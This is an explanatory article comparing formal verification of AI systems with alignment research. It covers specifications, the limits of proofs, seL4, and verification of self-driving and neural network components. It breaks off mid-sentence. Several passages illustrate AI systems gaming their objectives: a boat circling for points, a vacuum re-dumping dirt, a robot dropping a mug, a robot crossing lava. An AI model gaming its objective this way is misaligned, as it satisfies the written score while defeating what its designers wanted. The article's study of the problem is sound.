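# Formal specification and value specification: what divided AI verification from AI alignment

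## What were verified AI and AI alignment, and what did each mean by a specification?

Verified AI and AI alignment are research areas that took shape in the 2010s, both concerned with whether AI systems will behave as people want. Verified AI grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify, design and check systems. Its researchers wanted to prove that an AI system meets a written requirement. Alignment researchers doubted that anybody could write down the right requirement for a very capable system in the first place. Researchers in both fields called the requirement a "specification", but they often meant different things by the word.

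### Formal verification and its three inputs

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a mathematical requirement, or finding a counterexample. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. A program called a verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to check, Φ. It returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it normally also returns a counterexample, or error trace, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools also return a proof or certificate when the answer is yes.

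Suppose a program S switches two traffic lights at a crossing. E describes whatever outside the program can affect it, such as cars rolling over a road sensor at any moment. Φ is the requirement that the two lights are never green together. This system is small enough for the verifier to search every reachable state. It begins at the program's starting state, follows every step that the program and the traffic could take, repeats this from each new state, and stops when it finds no more. If none of these states has both lights green, the system satisfies Φ. If one does, the path that led to it is a counterexample, which an engineer can replay to find the bug.

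Φ is the formal specification, which Seshia and his co-authors define as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". If ξ is one complete run of the system, Φ(ξ) equals 1 when the run has the specified property and 0 when it does not. A yes means that Φ(ξ) = 1 for every run that S can produce in E, so a single run with Φ(ξ) = 0 is enough for a no.

Computer scientists distinguish two basic kinds of property. A safety property, such as the rule about the two green lights, requires that some bad thing never happens. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, for instance that each light turns green again and again. Engineers usually want both, since a crossing where both lights stay red forever satisfies the safety property but lets no traffic through.

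The environment model E matters as much as the property, because a positive result holds only for the surroundings that E describes. In the older applications, engineers dealt with this by making E deliberately loose, letting the outside world do anything within broad limits, including things it would never do in practice. A system that passes under this model also passes under real conditions, provided the model includes them. This produces some false alarms, where the verifier reports a failure that could not occur.

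### Objectives, and why they are a different kind of statement

An objective is what an AI system pursues because its designers built or trained it to. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, designers usually write the objective as a reward function: a number R(s, a, s′) for each step in which the system takes action a in state s and lands in state s′. The score of a whole run is the discounted sum of those numbers,

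G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected score. A utility function does the same job in decision theory, with numbers attached to outcomes instead of steps.

Many reinforcement learning researchers assume that reward can express any goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, according to which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing a sum of numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves around a four-by-three grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking straight into the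 fire and standing still forever are both failures, and the task doesn't rank one above the other. A designer who would rather the robot stand still than walk into the fire also needs a ranking of the failures, which a numerical quantity can provide and a goal alone cannot.

A property only separates allowed behaviors from forbidden ones, whereas an objective ranks all of them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines an objective specification as anything that ranks all of a system's possible policies, so that of any two, one is at least as good as the other. A formula in linear temporal logic, a standard language for writing properties with terms such as "always" and "eventually", is only true or false of each run.

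Researchers can translate between the two kinds of specification, up to a point. Subramani and colleagues turn a temporal-logic formula into an objective by ranking policies according to the probability that the formula is true. A policy that satisfies it in 99 runs out of 100 therefore beats one that satisfies it in 90, though a traditional verifier would reject both. Going the other way, Abel and colleagues point out that a set of acceptable policies is itself an ordering with only two ranks.

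The translations are not perfect. Abel and colleagues proved that each type of task they studied includes some that no reward function can capture if the reward depends only on the current step. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of writing objectives and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimize. Temporal logic could express a task that several of the reward-based schemes could not, and vice versa. Still, these are technical gaps between closely related formalisms, and verification researchers were already trying to narrow them. Seshia and colleagues wanted their field to move beyond yes/no answers, toward requirements that include costs and degrees of robustness. It would be hard to explain the division between the two fields by mathematical form alone.

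The two kinds of statement also differ in what happens when they are incomplete, and this difference seems to matter more. A formal specification can be partial and still do its job. An engineer who proves that two lights never show green together has learned something true and useful, even if the engineer forgot about pedestrians. But a system that maximizes an incomplete objective gives no weight to whatever the designer left out, and may sacrifice any amount of it for a slightly higher score. An objective for a powerful optimizer therefore has to be close to complete, or the designer needs some other safeguard.

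### The two fields

Formal methods had long been in use before anyone applied the name "verified AI". Chip designers used them routinely, and other engineers used them to find software bugs, security holes and faults in embedded systems, the computers built into other machines. Car makers had begun to use related methods that search simulations for violations of a formal specification without promising a proof. In July 2016, Seshia and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the new research agenda its name. They defined its aim as building AI systems that are "provably correct" when checked against requirements written in mathematics, and they drew their examples from self-driving and partly self-driving vehicles. They were writing about systems that contain learned components, such as a neural network that recognizes pedestrians, not about machines smarter than people.

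The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, set out its alignment research program in a technical report by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which sets two separate requirements, that the system pursue the goals it has and that those goals be good. They add a third challenge, building the system so that it helps its programmers correct it, since early versions will contain mistakes. They discuss the goals themselves under the heading "Value Specification", a convenient name for the problem of giving an AI system an objective that captures what people actually want. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write such an objective by hand and that systems would have to learn it, an approach known as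 value learning.

Berkeley had its own alignment group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) announced its launch at the end of August 2016, less than two months after the verified AI paper. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the center, and most of its funding came from a $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project. CHAI's stated aim is "provably beneficial systems".

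The phrase sounds like the verified AI paper, but the two programs would put different kinds of properties in the place of Φ. For Seshia and colleagues, Φ was a requirement that an engineer could state, such as a minimum distance between a car and other objects. For CHAI, it would be "beneficial", a word whose meaning, according to its mission statement, depends on properties of humans, so the work has to draw on the social sciences too. Proving that a system is beneficial would first require a mathematical account of what is good for people.

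The other main alignment groups worked inside AI companies. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark at OpenAI described a boat in a racing video game that learned to circle in a harbor because that earned more points than finishing the race. A DeepMind team, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), proposed training a separate model on user feedback to supply the reward. The team expected to use machine learning to capture the fuzzy concepts behind a user's intentions "rather than having to formally specify them", and thought that some intentions may have no precise formal statement.

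DeepMind also employed people who did verification, and they used "specification" in its older sense. A DeepMind post on robust and verified AI defined a specification as "some relationship that has to hold between the inputs and outputs" of a neural network, such as an upper limit on one of the outputs. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, used the word for "defining the purpose of the system", so the two groups could misunderstand each other when they discussed specifications.

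### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

The workshop took its usage from a scheme that Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2018, which can also sort out the confusion. In that scheme, the ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they write into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system's behavior shows it to be doing.

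Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the scheme with a robot that carries a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. When the robot runs, people might see it drop the mug from a height onto exactly the right spot. It would then score well on the formula but fail to do what the designer wanted. The fault lies in the formula, which has no term for a broken mug.

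Verified AI worked mainly on the step from design to behavior. Its researchers took a written requirement and asked whether the system would always meet it, using a model to find the answer in advance rather than watching the system run. For the mug, a verifier could establish that the robot always keeps its distance and always delivers on time. Alignment researchers typically worried about the earlier step, from what people want to what they write. That step is called value specification when the system is very capable and people want, roughly, a good outcome for everyone.

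This division of labor is only approximate. Verification researchers knew that specifications were hard to write, and Seshia and colleagues call writing a high-quality formal one a well-known difficulty even in areas where their methods succeed. Alignment researchers also worked on making a system meet its specification. The first challenge on MIRI's list is getting a system to reliably pursue the goal it is given, whatever that goal is, and Soares and Fallenstein thought this offered more questions that researchers could tackle at the time than value specification did. Later alignment researchers used the term "inner misalignment" for one failure of this kind, in which a trained system pursues something other than the objective it was trained on.

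So the two fields shared more of the problem than their slogans suggest, and any disagreement must lie in what each believed about the other's starting point. Did verification researchers think that people could supply an adequate Φ for an advanced AI system, and did alignment researchers think that verification depended on people supplying one? Did this difference keep the fields apart, or would they have worked separately anyway because one studied cars and the other studied machines that did not yet exist?

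## Why can a proof not show that its own specification is right?

A verifier takes the property Φ as one of its three inputs. It checks whether the system satisfies Φ and has no way to test whether Φ is the property people wanted. This limit is logical, so better tools would not remove it. Computer scientists were arguing about it by the mid-1980s, well before it became an issue in AI safety.

### The argument

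For AI systems, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Engineers usually call the work of checking validity "validation".

In their notation, φ is an assumption about the environment, so it belongs to what Seshia and colleagues call E. The requirement is ψ, which Seshia and colleagues call Φ. The argument then goes:

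1. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then behavior satisfies ψ".
2. φ may be false in the real world. The theorem then guarantees nothing, and the system may violate ψ.
3. φ may be true while ψ is the wrong requirement. The system then behaves exactly as the theorem predicts, and people dislike the result.
4. To rule out step 3 by proof, somebody would have to prove a further theorem: "if behavior satisfies ψ, then it is desirable".
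5. Nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable", so nobody can straightforwardly prove that theorem.

Someone could respond to step 5 by writing the missing definition, ψ′. A verifier could then check whether ψ implies ψ′, which may be well worth knowing. But ψ′ is also a formula that a person wrote, so the same question applies to it as to ψ, and however many definitions people add, no proof shows that the last one is right.

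Russell and colleagues also mention a mixed case, where satisfying the requirement ψ does harm only because the assumption φ is false. Suppose a heater must switch on whenever its sensor reads below 18 degrees, on the assumption that the sensor measures the room's temperature. If somebody moves the sensor next to an open window, the heater still meets its requirement, but the room gets far too hot.

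Russell and colleagues illustrate a requirement that is itself wrong with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. Its owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dirt container, so it dumps the dirt on the floor, cleans it up, and dumps it again. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, ten rounds of this count as a kilogram. A verifier checking the property "collects at least 500 grams a day" would correctly report that the robot satisfies it, but the owner should have asked for a clean floor. They add that such errors are everywhere in software verification, where people commonly find a correct specification harder to write than correct code.

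### A sorting program that meets its specification

The same thing happens with very small programs. Suppose a student wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this requirement for the list A that the program returns:

if position i comes before position j, then A[i] < A[j].

One program that meets the specification returns an empty list every time. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so no pair can break the rule. Another program ignores the numbers it receives and returns their positions, which programmers count from 0. Given [3,1,2], it returns [0,1,2], and all three pairs pass because 0 < 1, 0 < 2 and 1 < 2. A verifier would accept both programs.

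The student notices the fault by running the program and seeing that a 3 in the input is missing from the output. The formula is logically fine and describes increasing lists, but the student forgot to add that the output should contain the same numbers as the input, probably because this seems too obvious to a person to mention.

So the student adds the condition that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. Of the six ways to arrange [3,1,2], only [1,2,3] is increasing, and both bad programs now fail. But the only rearrangement of [2,2] is [2,2] itself, which breaks the rule because 2 is not less than 2. This input has no legal output, so no program can meet the specification. The fault was there from the start, but the original requirement hid it by accepting [0,1] for this input. The student also discovers this fault in a different way, because every proof attempt fails, and for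 any program the student tries, the verifier can return a list that contains a repeated number. Changing "<" to "≤" repairs the specification.

| Requirement on the output | Legal outputs for [3,1,2] | Legal outputs for [2,2] |
|---|---|---|
| Each number less than the next | [], [0,1,2], [1,2,3] and endless others | [], [0,1] and endless others |
| The same, and a rearrangement of the input | [1,2,3] | none |
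| Each number at most the next, and a rearrangement of the input | [1,2,3] | [2,2] |

For plain numbers this is enough. If the student later uses the program to sort emails by date, two emails with the same date may come out in either order. Some users will want them to stay in the order they arrived, so whether this counts as a fault depends on the users.

### The quarrel over program correctness

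In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox, presented *The Limits of Correctness* at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The paper began with an American early-warning station in Greenland which, on October 5, 1960, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers had not thought of the moon and so would have left it out of the specification as well.

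Smith argued that a so-called proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. The program describes how to do something, and the specification describes what the result should be. People write both and can make mistakes in either. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

Smith's example is a program that must take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. The user enters 14 and expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, and it comes with a valid proof. The user adds that neither answer may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. A longer example is a contract for refrigerators. The buyer can specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a volume, a price and a limit on electricity, and still get a cold plastic bag or a machine that flings out projectiles when somebody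 opens the door. Contracts between people work because both sides fill the gaps with common sense, which programs at the time did not have.

Smith did think these proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces people to spell out their assumptions and often leads them to find mistakes. But Smith put more weight on experience with a system in its real setting as evidence that it would do the right thing. This was a pointed remark in 1985, when the US government was planning a missile defense system of perhaps ten million lines of code that nobody could try out under real conditions.

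In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the different and more provocative argument that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs running on machines, which are physical processes. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". In the terms of Russell and colleagues, this is a claim about φ. A chip may fail to behave as its description says, and people can find out only from experience. Fetzer's argument does not address whether ψ is what anybody wanted, so it is the less interesting of the two criticisms for AI.

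Fetzer's argument caused a much bigger row, though. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers accused him of attacking a "straw man". They said that nobody in their field promised certainty about physical machines, and that many of its technical papers carefully set out the limits. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised just that. Hoare had indeed written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text.

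John McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) is the most useful reply on the subject of specifications. McCarthy, a founder of AI research, rejected Fetzer's conclusions but listed several ways a verified program could still go wrong. The machine, its manual, the compiler or the verifier might be faulty, or the specification might not describe what the customer wanted. His only remedy for the last problem was "Redundant specifications help here", meaning that people should state what they want in more than one way.

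McCarthy also distinguished two kinds of specification, using the example of a program that helps control landings at an airport. One kind covers only what the program receives and sends, such as a requirement that it clear an airplane to land only after the airplane ahead has left the runway. Whether the program meets this kind is a purely mathematical question. The other kind requires the airplanes to land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots and the absence of airplanes not using the system. McCarthy thought that people could sometimes prove this too, if they had a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes. The proof would be only as good as that theory, which takes the place of φ.

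Later writers have mostly sided with the verification researchers. Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, refutes the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if that specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but it also shows how little a proof can be worth. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would give up testing completely. That seems right, although such people did exist. McCarthy's own paper describes the goal of program verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases.

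Smith's point has lasted better. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, wrote in a 2020 column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She added that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Nobody on either side of the 1989 quarrel claimed that a proof could show that its own specification was right. Verification researchers had already heard this point many times when alignment researchers raised it, as MIRI did in a 2013 essay on proofs.

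### What formal checks can catch

Formal methods can still detect some faults in a specification without any knowledge of what people want.

One check detects requirements that a system meets trivially. Suppose a crossing must satisfy "whenever a pedestrian presses the button, the walk light eventually comes on". If the environment model contains no pedestrians, nobody ever presses the button, and the property holds however the lights behave. To detect this, the verifier replaces the second half of the property with something false and checks "whenever a pedestrian presses the button, something impossible happens". If that passes too, the button is never pressed in the model, and the original result did not depend on the lights.

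The check catches the student's program that returns an empty list. "If i comes before j, something impossible happens" still holds for that program, because an empty list never has an i before a j. The check misses the program that returns positions, because its lists contain pairs and the numbers in them are increasing. A cruder test that asks only whether the requirement mentions the input would catch that program.

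Another check looks for contradictions. An automated solver can check whether every input has at least one legal output, and report the counterexample [2,2] before anybody has written a program. Checking the assumptions is even more important. If φ contradicts itself, no environment satisfies it, and "if φ then ψ" is true for any ψ. An engineer who accidentally assumes two incompatible things about the traffic can then prove that the crossing is safe, and also that it is unsafe.

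In Smith's number problem, neither check finds anything wrong with 1 × 14 or −1 × −14. If the user then requires both answers to be greater than 1, the contradiction check finds a problem, because a prime number such as 7 no longer has a legal answer. But the check cannot determine what the program should do with 7.

The most powerful method is to prove that a long specification implies a short property that people can judge. For sorting, the short property might be that the first number in the output is never larger than any number in the input. This method adds a proof to McCarthy's redundancy. The best-known large example is the operating-system kernel seL4.

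### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel, then about 8,700 lines, does only what its specification allows. This property is called functional correctness. It implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, if the proof's assumptions hold. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools and methods, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel.

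Through this work, the team found 144 defects in the C code and also changed the specification. While connecting their most abstract description of the kernel to a more detailed one, they made about 300 changes to the abstract description and 200 to the detailed one. About half of these changes related to real bugs in the design or the algorithms. Smith had already written in 1985 that people who try to show that a program and a specification agree almost always have to adjust both.

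seL4's page *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions. The hardware has to work as the model describes. About 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version have to be correct, and so do about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C code into machine code, was correct, but the team later removed that assumption for some versions with a further proof. Some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and the page gives the example of a cosmic ray changing a bit of memory.

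All this concerns whether the code follows the specification, not whether the specification describes a secure kernel. *Provable Security*, by Klein, Murray and colleagues, reports how the team checked the specification itself. They took a simple rule from the security literature, that a program may read or change an object only if it holds a capability for doing so. A capability is a token that names the object and the permitted actions. They also required that programs cannot obtain new permissions improperly. Then they checked whether the specification enforced these rules.

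The specification had two flaws, both true security violations. One let a program turn read-only access to a thread, a unit of running code, into read-write access. The other let a program change the state of the system using a capability that was nominally read-only. Because the code provably followed the specification, it had the same flaws. Nobody had paid these permissions much attention, because the designers had since found better ways to build secure systems without them. The team removed the permissions, and updating the proof took less than a person-week.

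In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues then proved that a program running on the kernel cannot change data without permission or gain more authority than a written policy gives it. This time they found no violations. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving integrity directly for the C code would have taken at least as much effort as the original proof, which they put at 25 person-years, somewhat above the team's earlier figure. Proving it for the much simpler specification took less than 10 person-months, and the earlier proof carried the result over to the code.

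This is good evidence that formal methods can find real faults in a specification, and with little effort once a proof connects it to the code. But the short property became longer than its textbook version. In seL4, permission to send a message includes permission to change four objects, including the receiving thread's state. Each time Klein and colleagues found such an exception, they either changed the kernel or made the property more complicated. The theorem also depends on the policy, which somebody has to write for each system. In Sewell and colleagues' example, a device connects one terminal to either of two networks that must stay apart, and the switching component has access to both. The theorem does not cover that component, so somebody has to verify its behavior separately.

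According to the seL4 project's account of its proofs, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. People have found small defects in the surrounding parts that the proofs assume are correct, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. So the failures have come from where Russell and colleagues would look for them. Two came from a specification that allowed too much, and the others came from false assumptions.

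### The last step

seL4 now has a chain of proofs from the C code to the specification, and from the specification to a statement about who can change what. Whether that statement captures what users mean by a secure system is a human judgment. The project's documentation states that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The team also tests code it has already proved correct, partly to check whether the specification matches what the developers had in mind.

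How much this matters depends on how hard it is to judge whether the specification is right. Most computer users can understand and would agree with the rule that data cannot be changed without permission, and security researchers had studied it for decades before anyone proved it of seL4. It is harder to agree on what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. Russell and colleagues expected that ethicists and computer scientists would have to write such rules together, after somebody had decided what good behavior on the road means.

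## How did verification researchers expect to obtain specifications for AI systems?

Verification researchers did not assume that they would be given a complete specification Φ for an AI system. When Seshia and colleagues proposed verified AI in July 2016, they listed formal specification as one of five challenges. The others were modeling the environment, modeling the system, generating data for training and testing, and making the tools work on larger systems. They expected good specifications, already hard to write, to be even harder to write for AI.

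Seshia and colleagues gave the example of the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects in a camera image. The student with the sorting program could eventually define a correct output, but nobody has a formula that takes the numbers in an image and returns 1 exactly when the image shows a person. Seshia and colleagues called writing a specification for such a component hard, and perhaps "even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test, where the standard is whether a machine can pass for a human. Seshia (2021) asked "How do you specify 'a car'?" in the lecture slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*.

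### Specifying the whole vehicle

Verification researchers proposed specifying the whole system instead of the AI component inside it. They called this an end-to-end or system-level specification, and thought it would be easier to write "in many if not most cases". For example, the requirement that a self-driving car keep a minimum distance from other objects while moving can be stated without mentioning neural networks.

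Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, worked this out for an automatic emergency brake. A camera takes pictures of the road, a neural network decides whether they show an obstacle, and a controller applies the brakes if they do. With a minimum distance of 5 meters, the requirement is

G_[0,T] (moving ⇒ d ≥ 5).

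G means "always", here from time 0 to time T, and d is the distance to the obstacle in meters. The formula is written in signal temporal logic, which extends linear temporal logic to quantities that vary over time, such as speed and distance.

The language also gives each run a score, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. If the car is moving throughout, the score is the smallest value of d, minus 5. Suppose the sensor records distances of 12, 8 and 6 meters. The smallest is 6, so the score is 1, and the car had a meter to spare. If the last distance were 4 meters instead, the score would be −1, and the car would have come a meter too close. A program that searches for failures can use these scores to guide its search. If one starting speed gives a score of 4 and a slightly higher one gives 1, an even higher speed is worth trying.

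Seshia and colleagues described this property as "straightforward" to specify. It is easy to write, but it leaves out most of what people want from a car. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies it, because the car is never moving. So does a car that stops for every shadow. A car doing 100 km/h just 6 meters behind another also satisfies it on any run where the car in front doesn't brake, although the gap is less than a quarter of a second. The property can also be too strict. If "obstacle" includes parked cars, nobody could drive down an ordinary street without violating it.

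An engineer could fix each of these faults, for instance by making the required distance grow with speed and adding a requirement that the car eventually arrives. The 2022 version of the paper acknowledges that such a specification has many nuances. Even the crude property is worth checking, since a car that violates it at high speed has a serious fault. But the property would make a bad objective, because a system that maximized the score would stay as far as possible from everything, even if that meant never driving anywhere.

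### Working back to the neural network

The next step was to work out what the requirement on the car implied for the network. This is difficult because an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels in three colors has 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, which makes 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible images. Dreossi and colleagues avoided searching them all by first asking when the network's mistakes could matter.

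They ran the simulated car with an imaginary network that is always right, then with one that is always wrong, and compared the results. Suppose the obstacle stands still, the run lasts 10 seconds, and the car slows by 8 meters per second every second once it sees the obstacle.

| Speed and distance at the start | Network always right | Network always wrong | Do mistakes matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
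| 10 m/s, 200 m | Safe | Safe, because the car covers only 100 m | No |
| 20 m/s, 100 m | Safe, because the car stops within 25 m | Too close | Yes |
| 30 m/s, 20 m | Too close, because stopping takes 56 m | Too close | No |

Only cases like the one in the middle row need further analysis. Dreossi and colleagues then generated road pictures with a car at the relevant distances, varying its position and the brightness, and ran the real network on them. Whenever the network missed the car, they used the simulator to check whether that mistake would make the vehicle violate the requirement.

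They tested two well-known image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 such pictures. AlexNet did better when the car was in one of the two lanes than when it was in the middle of the road, possibly because its training data had too few pictures of the latter. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, but one was isolated in a region where its answers were otherwise correct, an error that random testing could easily miss. Seshia later showed two of Inception-v3's mistakes side by side, one "not of concern" and the other "a real hazard", a difference nobody could have detected by looking at the network alone.

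The researchers could count mistakes without a definition of a car because they had put the car into each picture themselves. The simulator also provided the true distance d. On a real road, the vehicle has to determine what counts as an object and how far away it is, and Seshia and colleagues noted in the 2016 agenda that the requirement assumes there are sensors to check it. Radar may measure a distance without recognizing a car, but anything that depends on what the object is, such as leaving more room for a child than for a traffic cone, again involves the concept that nobody could specify.

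Dreossi and colleagues did not expect the method to prove such a system correct. Its search continues until it finds a failure or runs out of computing time, so it can end without showing that the car is safe. The method also does not produce a specification for the deep neural network (DNN). In the 2018 survey *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues described the derived constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples "rather than a specification for the DNN itself". The 2022 version of the verified AI paper treats them as a component-level specification. The earlier description seems more accurate, because a list of distances at which mistakes are dangerous does not define the right answer for a given picture.

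### Mining specifications from behavior

Seshia and colleagues thought a "likely specification" would be enough for testing the component itself. They proposed to get one by specification mining, in which a program infers a requirement from recorded behavior or other evidence. For example, an engineer might record 1,000 runs of a braking controller and find that the brakes always engage within 0.3 seconds of a detection. That limit would become a candidate requirement, and a later version of the controller that takes 0.8 seconds would fail it.

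A requirement mined this way describes what the system already does, so it is close to what Ortega calls the revealed specification. If the controller has always been too slow, the mined requirement will allow it to stay too slow. The program needs evidence from people to learn what they want.

The 2016 agenda already included a way to get such evidence, but for a different purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain somebody's observed actions. Seshia and colleagues proposed using it to model human drivers, so that a verifier could predict what the people around the car would do. They warned that its accuracy depends on the data and on which features of the situation the designer chose to include. The inferred rewards belonged in the environment model E, and an engineer still had to write the car's own specification, Φ, rather than learn it this way.

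By October 2017, members of the same Berkeley group were applying the technique to Φ. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues adapted inverse reinforcement learning to return a yes/no specification instead of a reward function. One of their reasons was that people are bad at foreseeing when a reward will have unintended consequences, which the researchers called a serious problem for AI safety.

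They illustrated the problem with a robot in a grid that has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. A standard method inferred a reward from demonstrations, and a robot maximizing that reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one charging tile, the highest-scoring route under the same reward went through the lava. The inferred reward penalized touching lava but didn't rule it out, and in the changed grid the robot scored higher by accepting the penalty. A yes/no requirement such as "never touch lava" forbids that route wherever the charging tiles are.

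To choose among candidate specifications, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared the demonstrator with somebody acting at random. Let n be the number of demonstrations, p the share of them that satisfy a candidate φ, and q the chance that random actions would satisfy it. If p is at least q, the probability of φ is roughly proportional to

exp(n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]).

If every demonstration satisfies φ, this simplifies to (1/q)ⁿ. Suppose five demonstrations all reach a charger and avoid lava. Random movement avoids lava half the time, so "avoid lava" scores 2⁵ = 32. Random movement reaches a charger without touching lava one time in 20, so "reach a charger and avoid lava" scores 20⁵ = 3.2 million and is 100,000 times as likely as "avoid lava". "Do anything" scores 1, because random movement always satisfies it. The method therefore gives trivial requirements low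 scores, even though a verifier would accept them.

But the formula favors any requirement that random actions rarely meet. "Repeat one of these five routes exactly" would score higher still, although the demonstrator probably didn't care about the exact route. The researchers prevent this by limiting the candidates to a list they supply. People no longer have to write the requirement, but they have to choose a list that contains it and leaves out overly specific ones like this.

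The simplest forms of the method were slow because a requirement about a whole run can depend on everything that happened earlier. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the running time of a later version from exponential to polynomial in the length of the run. This helps with longer tasks, but not with choosing the candidate specifications.

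### How the agenda changed between 2016 and 2022

Successive versions of the verified AI paper gave more attention to how machine learning researchers express what they want. In the October 2017 version, Seshia and colleagues suggest connecting yes/no requirements with reward functions by using logics that also give a numerical score, like the one for the braking car.

By about 2020, the group had divided the specification challenge into several problems. Its website, Berkeley Learn Verify, lists tasks that are hard to formalize, the combination of yes/no and numerical requirements, and the gap between data and logic. The last problem came from how people build learned systems. A developer who trains a network to recognize pedestrians typically supplies labeled pictures, and the labels are the only statement of the correct answer. The 2022 version of the paper discusses this use of data as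 a specification. The labels cover a finite set of pictures and may be biased or come from people who are not experts, whereas a logical specification covers every possible input.

The proposed remedy was again specification mining, and by 2022 its uses included inferring human intent from demonstrations and from interactions among people and AI systems. So verification researchers had come to expect systems to learn part of Φ from people. They still had modest tasks in mind, like charging without touching lava, and were not trying to infer everything that people value. The 2022 version also states that a mined specification often need not be exact or readable by humans. That may be fine for generating tests, but people can't easily check an unreadable specification against what they wanted.

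### What researchers actually proved about neural networks

Meanwhile, other researchers were verifying neural networks directly, and they needed requirements that they could write at once. The most common was local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if

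for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

The condition on the left means that no number in the input changes by more than δ. For a picture, this limits how much each pixel can change. Failures are easy to produce. The DeepMind post *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a sloth that a network recognizes with over 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 per pixel, which people can't see, the network classifies it as a race car with equal confidence.

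Local robustness is popular partly because researchers can specify it without defining what a sloth is. It requires only that pictures close to a given picture x get the same label as x, even if that label is wrong. A network that labels every picture a sloth is perfectly robust, and a network that mislabels x must also mislabel nearby pictures to satisfy the property. Researchers can't require the property for all inputs at once, because a long series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a sloth into a picture of a race car. If no tiny change may alter the label, both pictures must get the same one. Somebody has to decide where the label should change, and that takes knowledge of sloths and cars.

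Katz and colleagues also proved properties with more content. They studied a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, consisting of 45 small networks. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to another aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and gives a score to each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score wins. One property reads, with distance in feet and speeds in feet per second:

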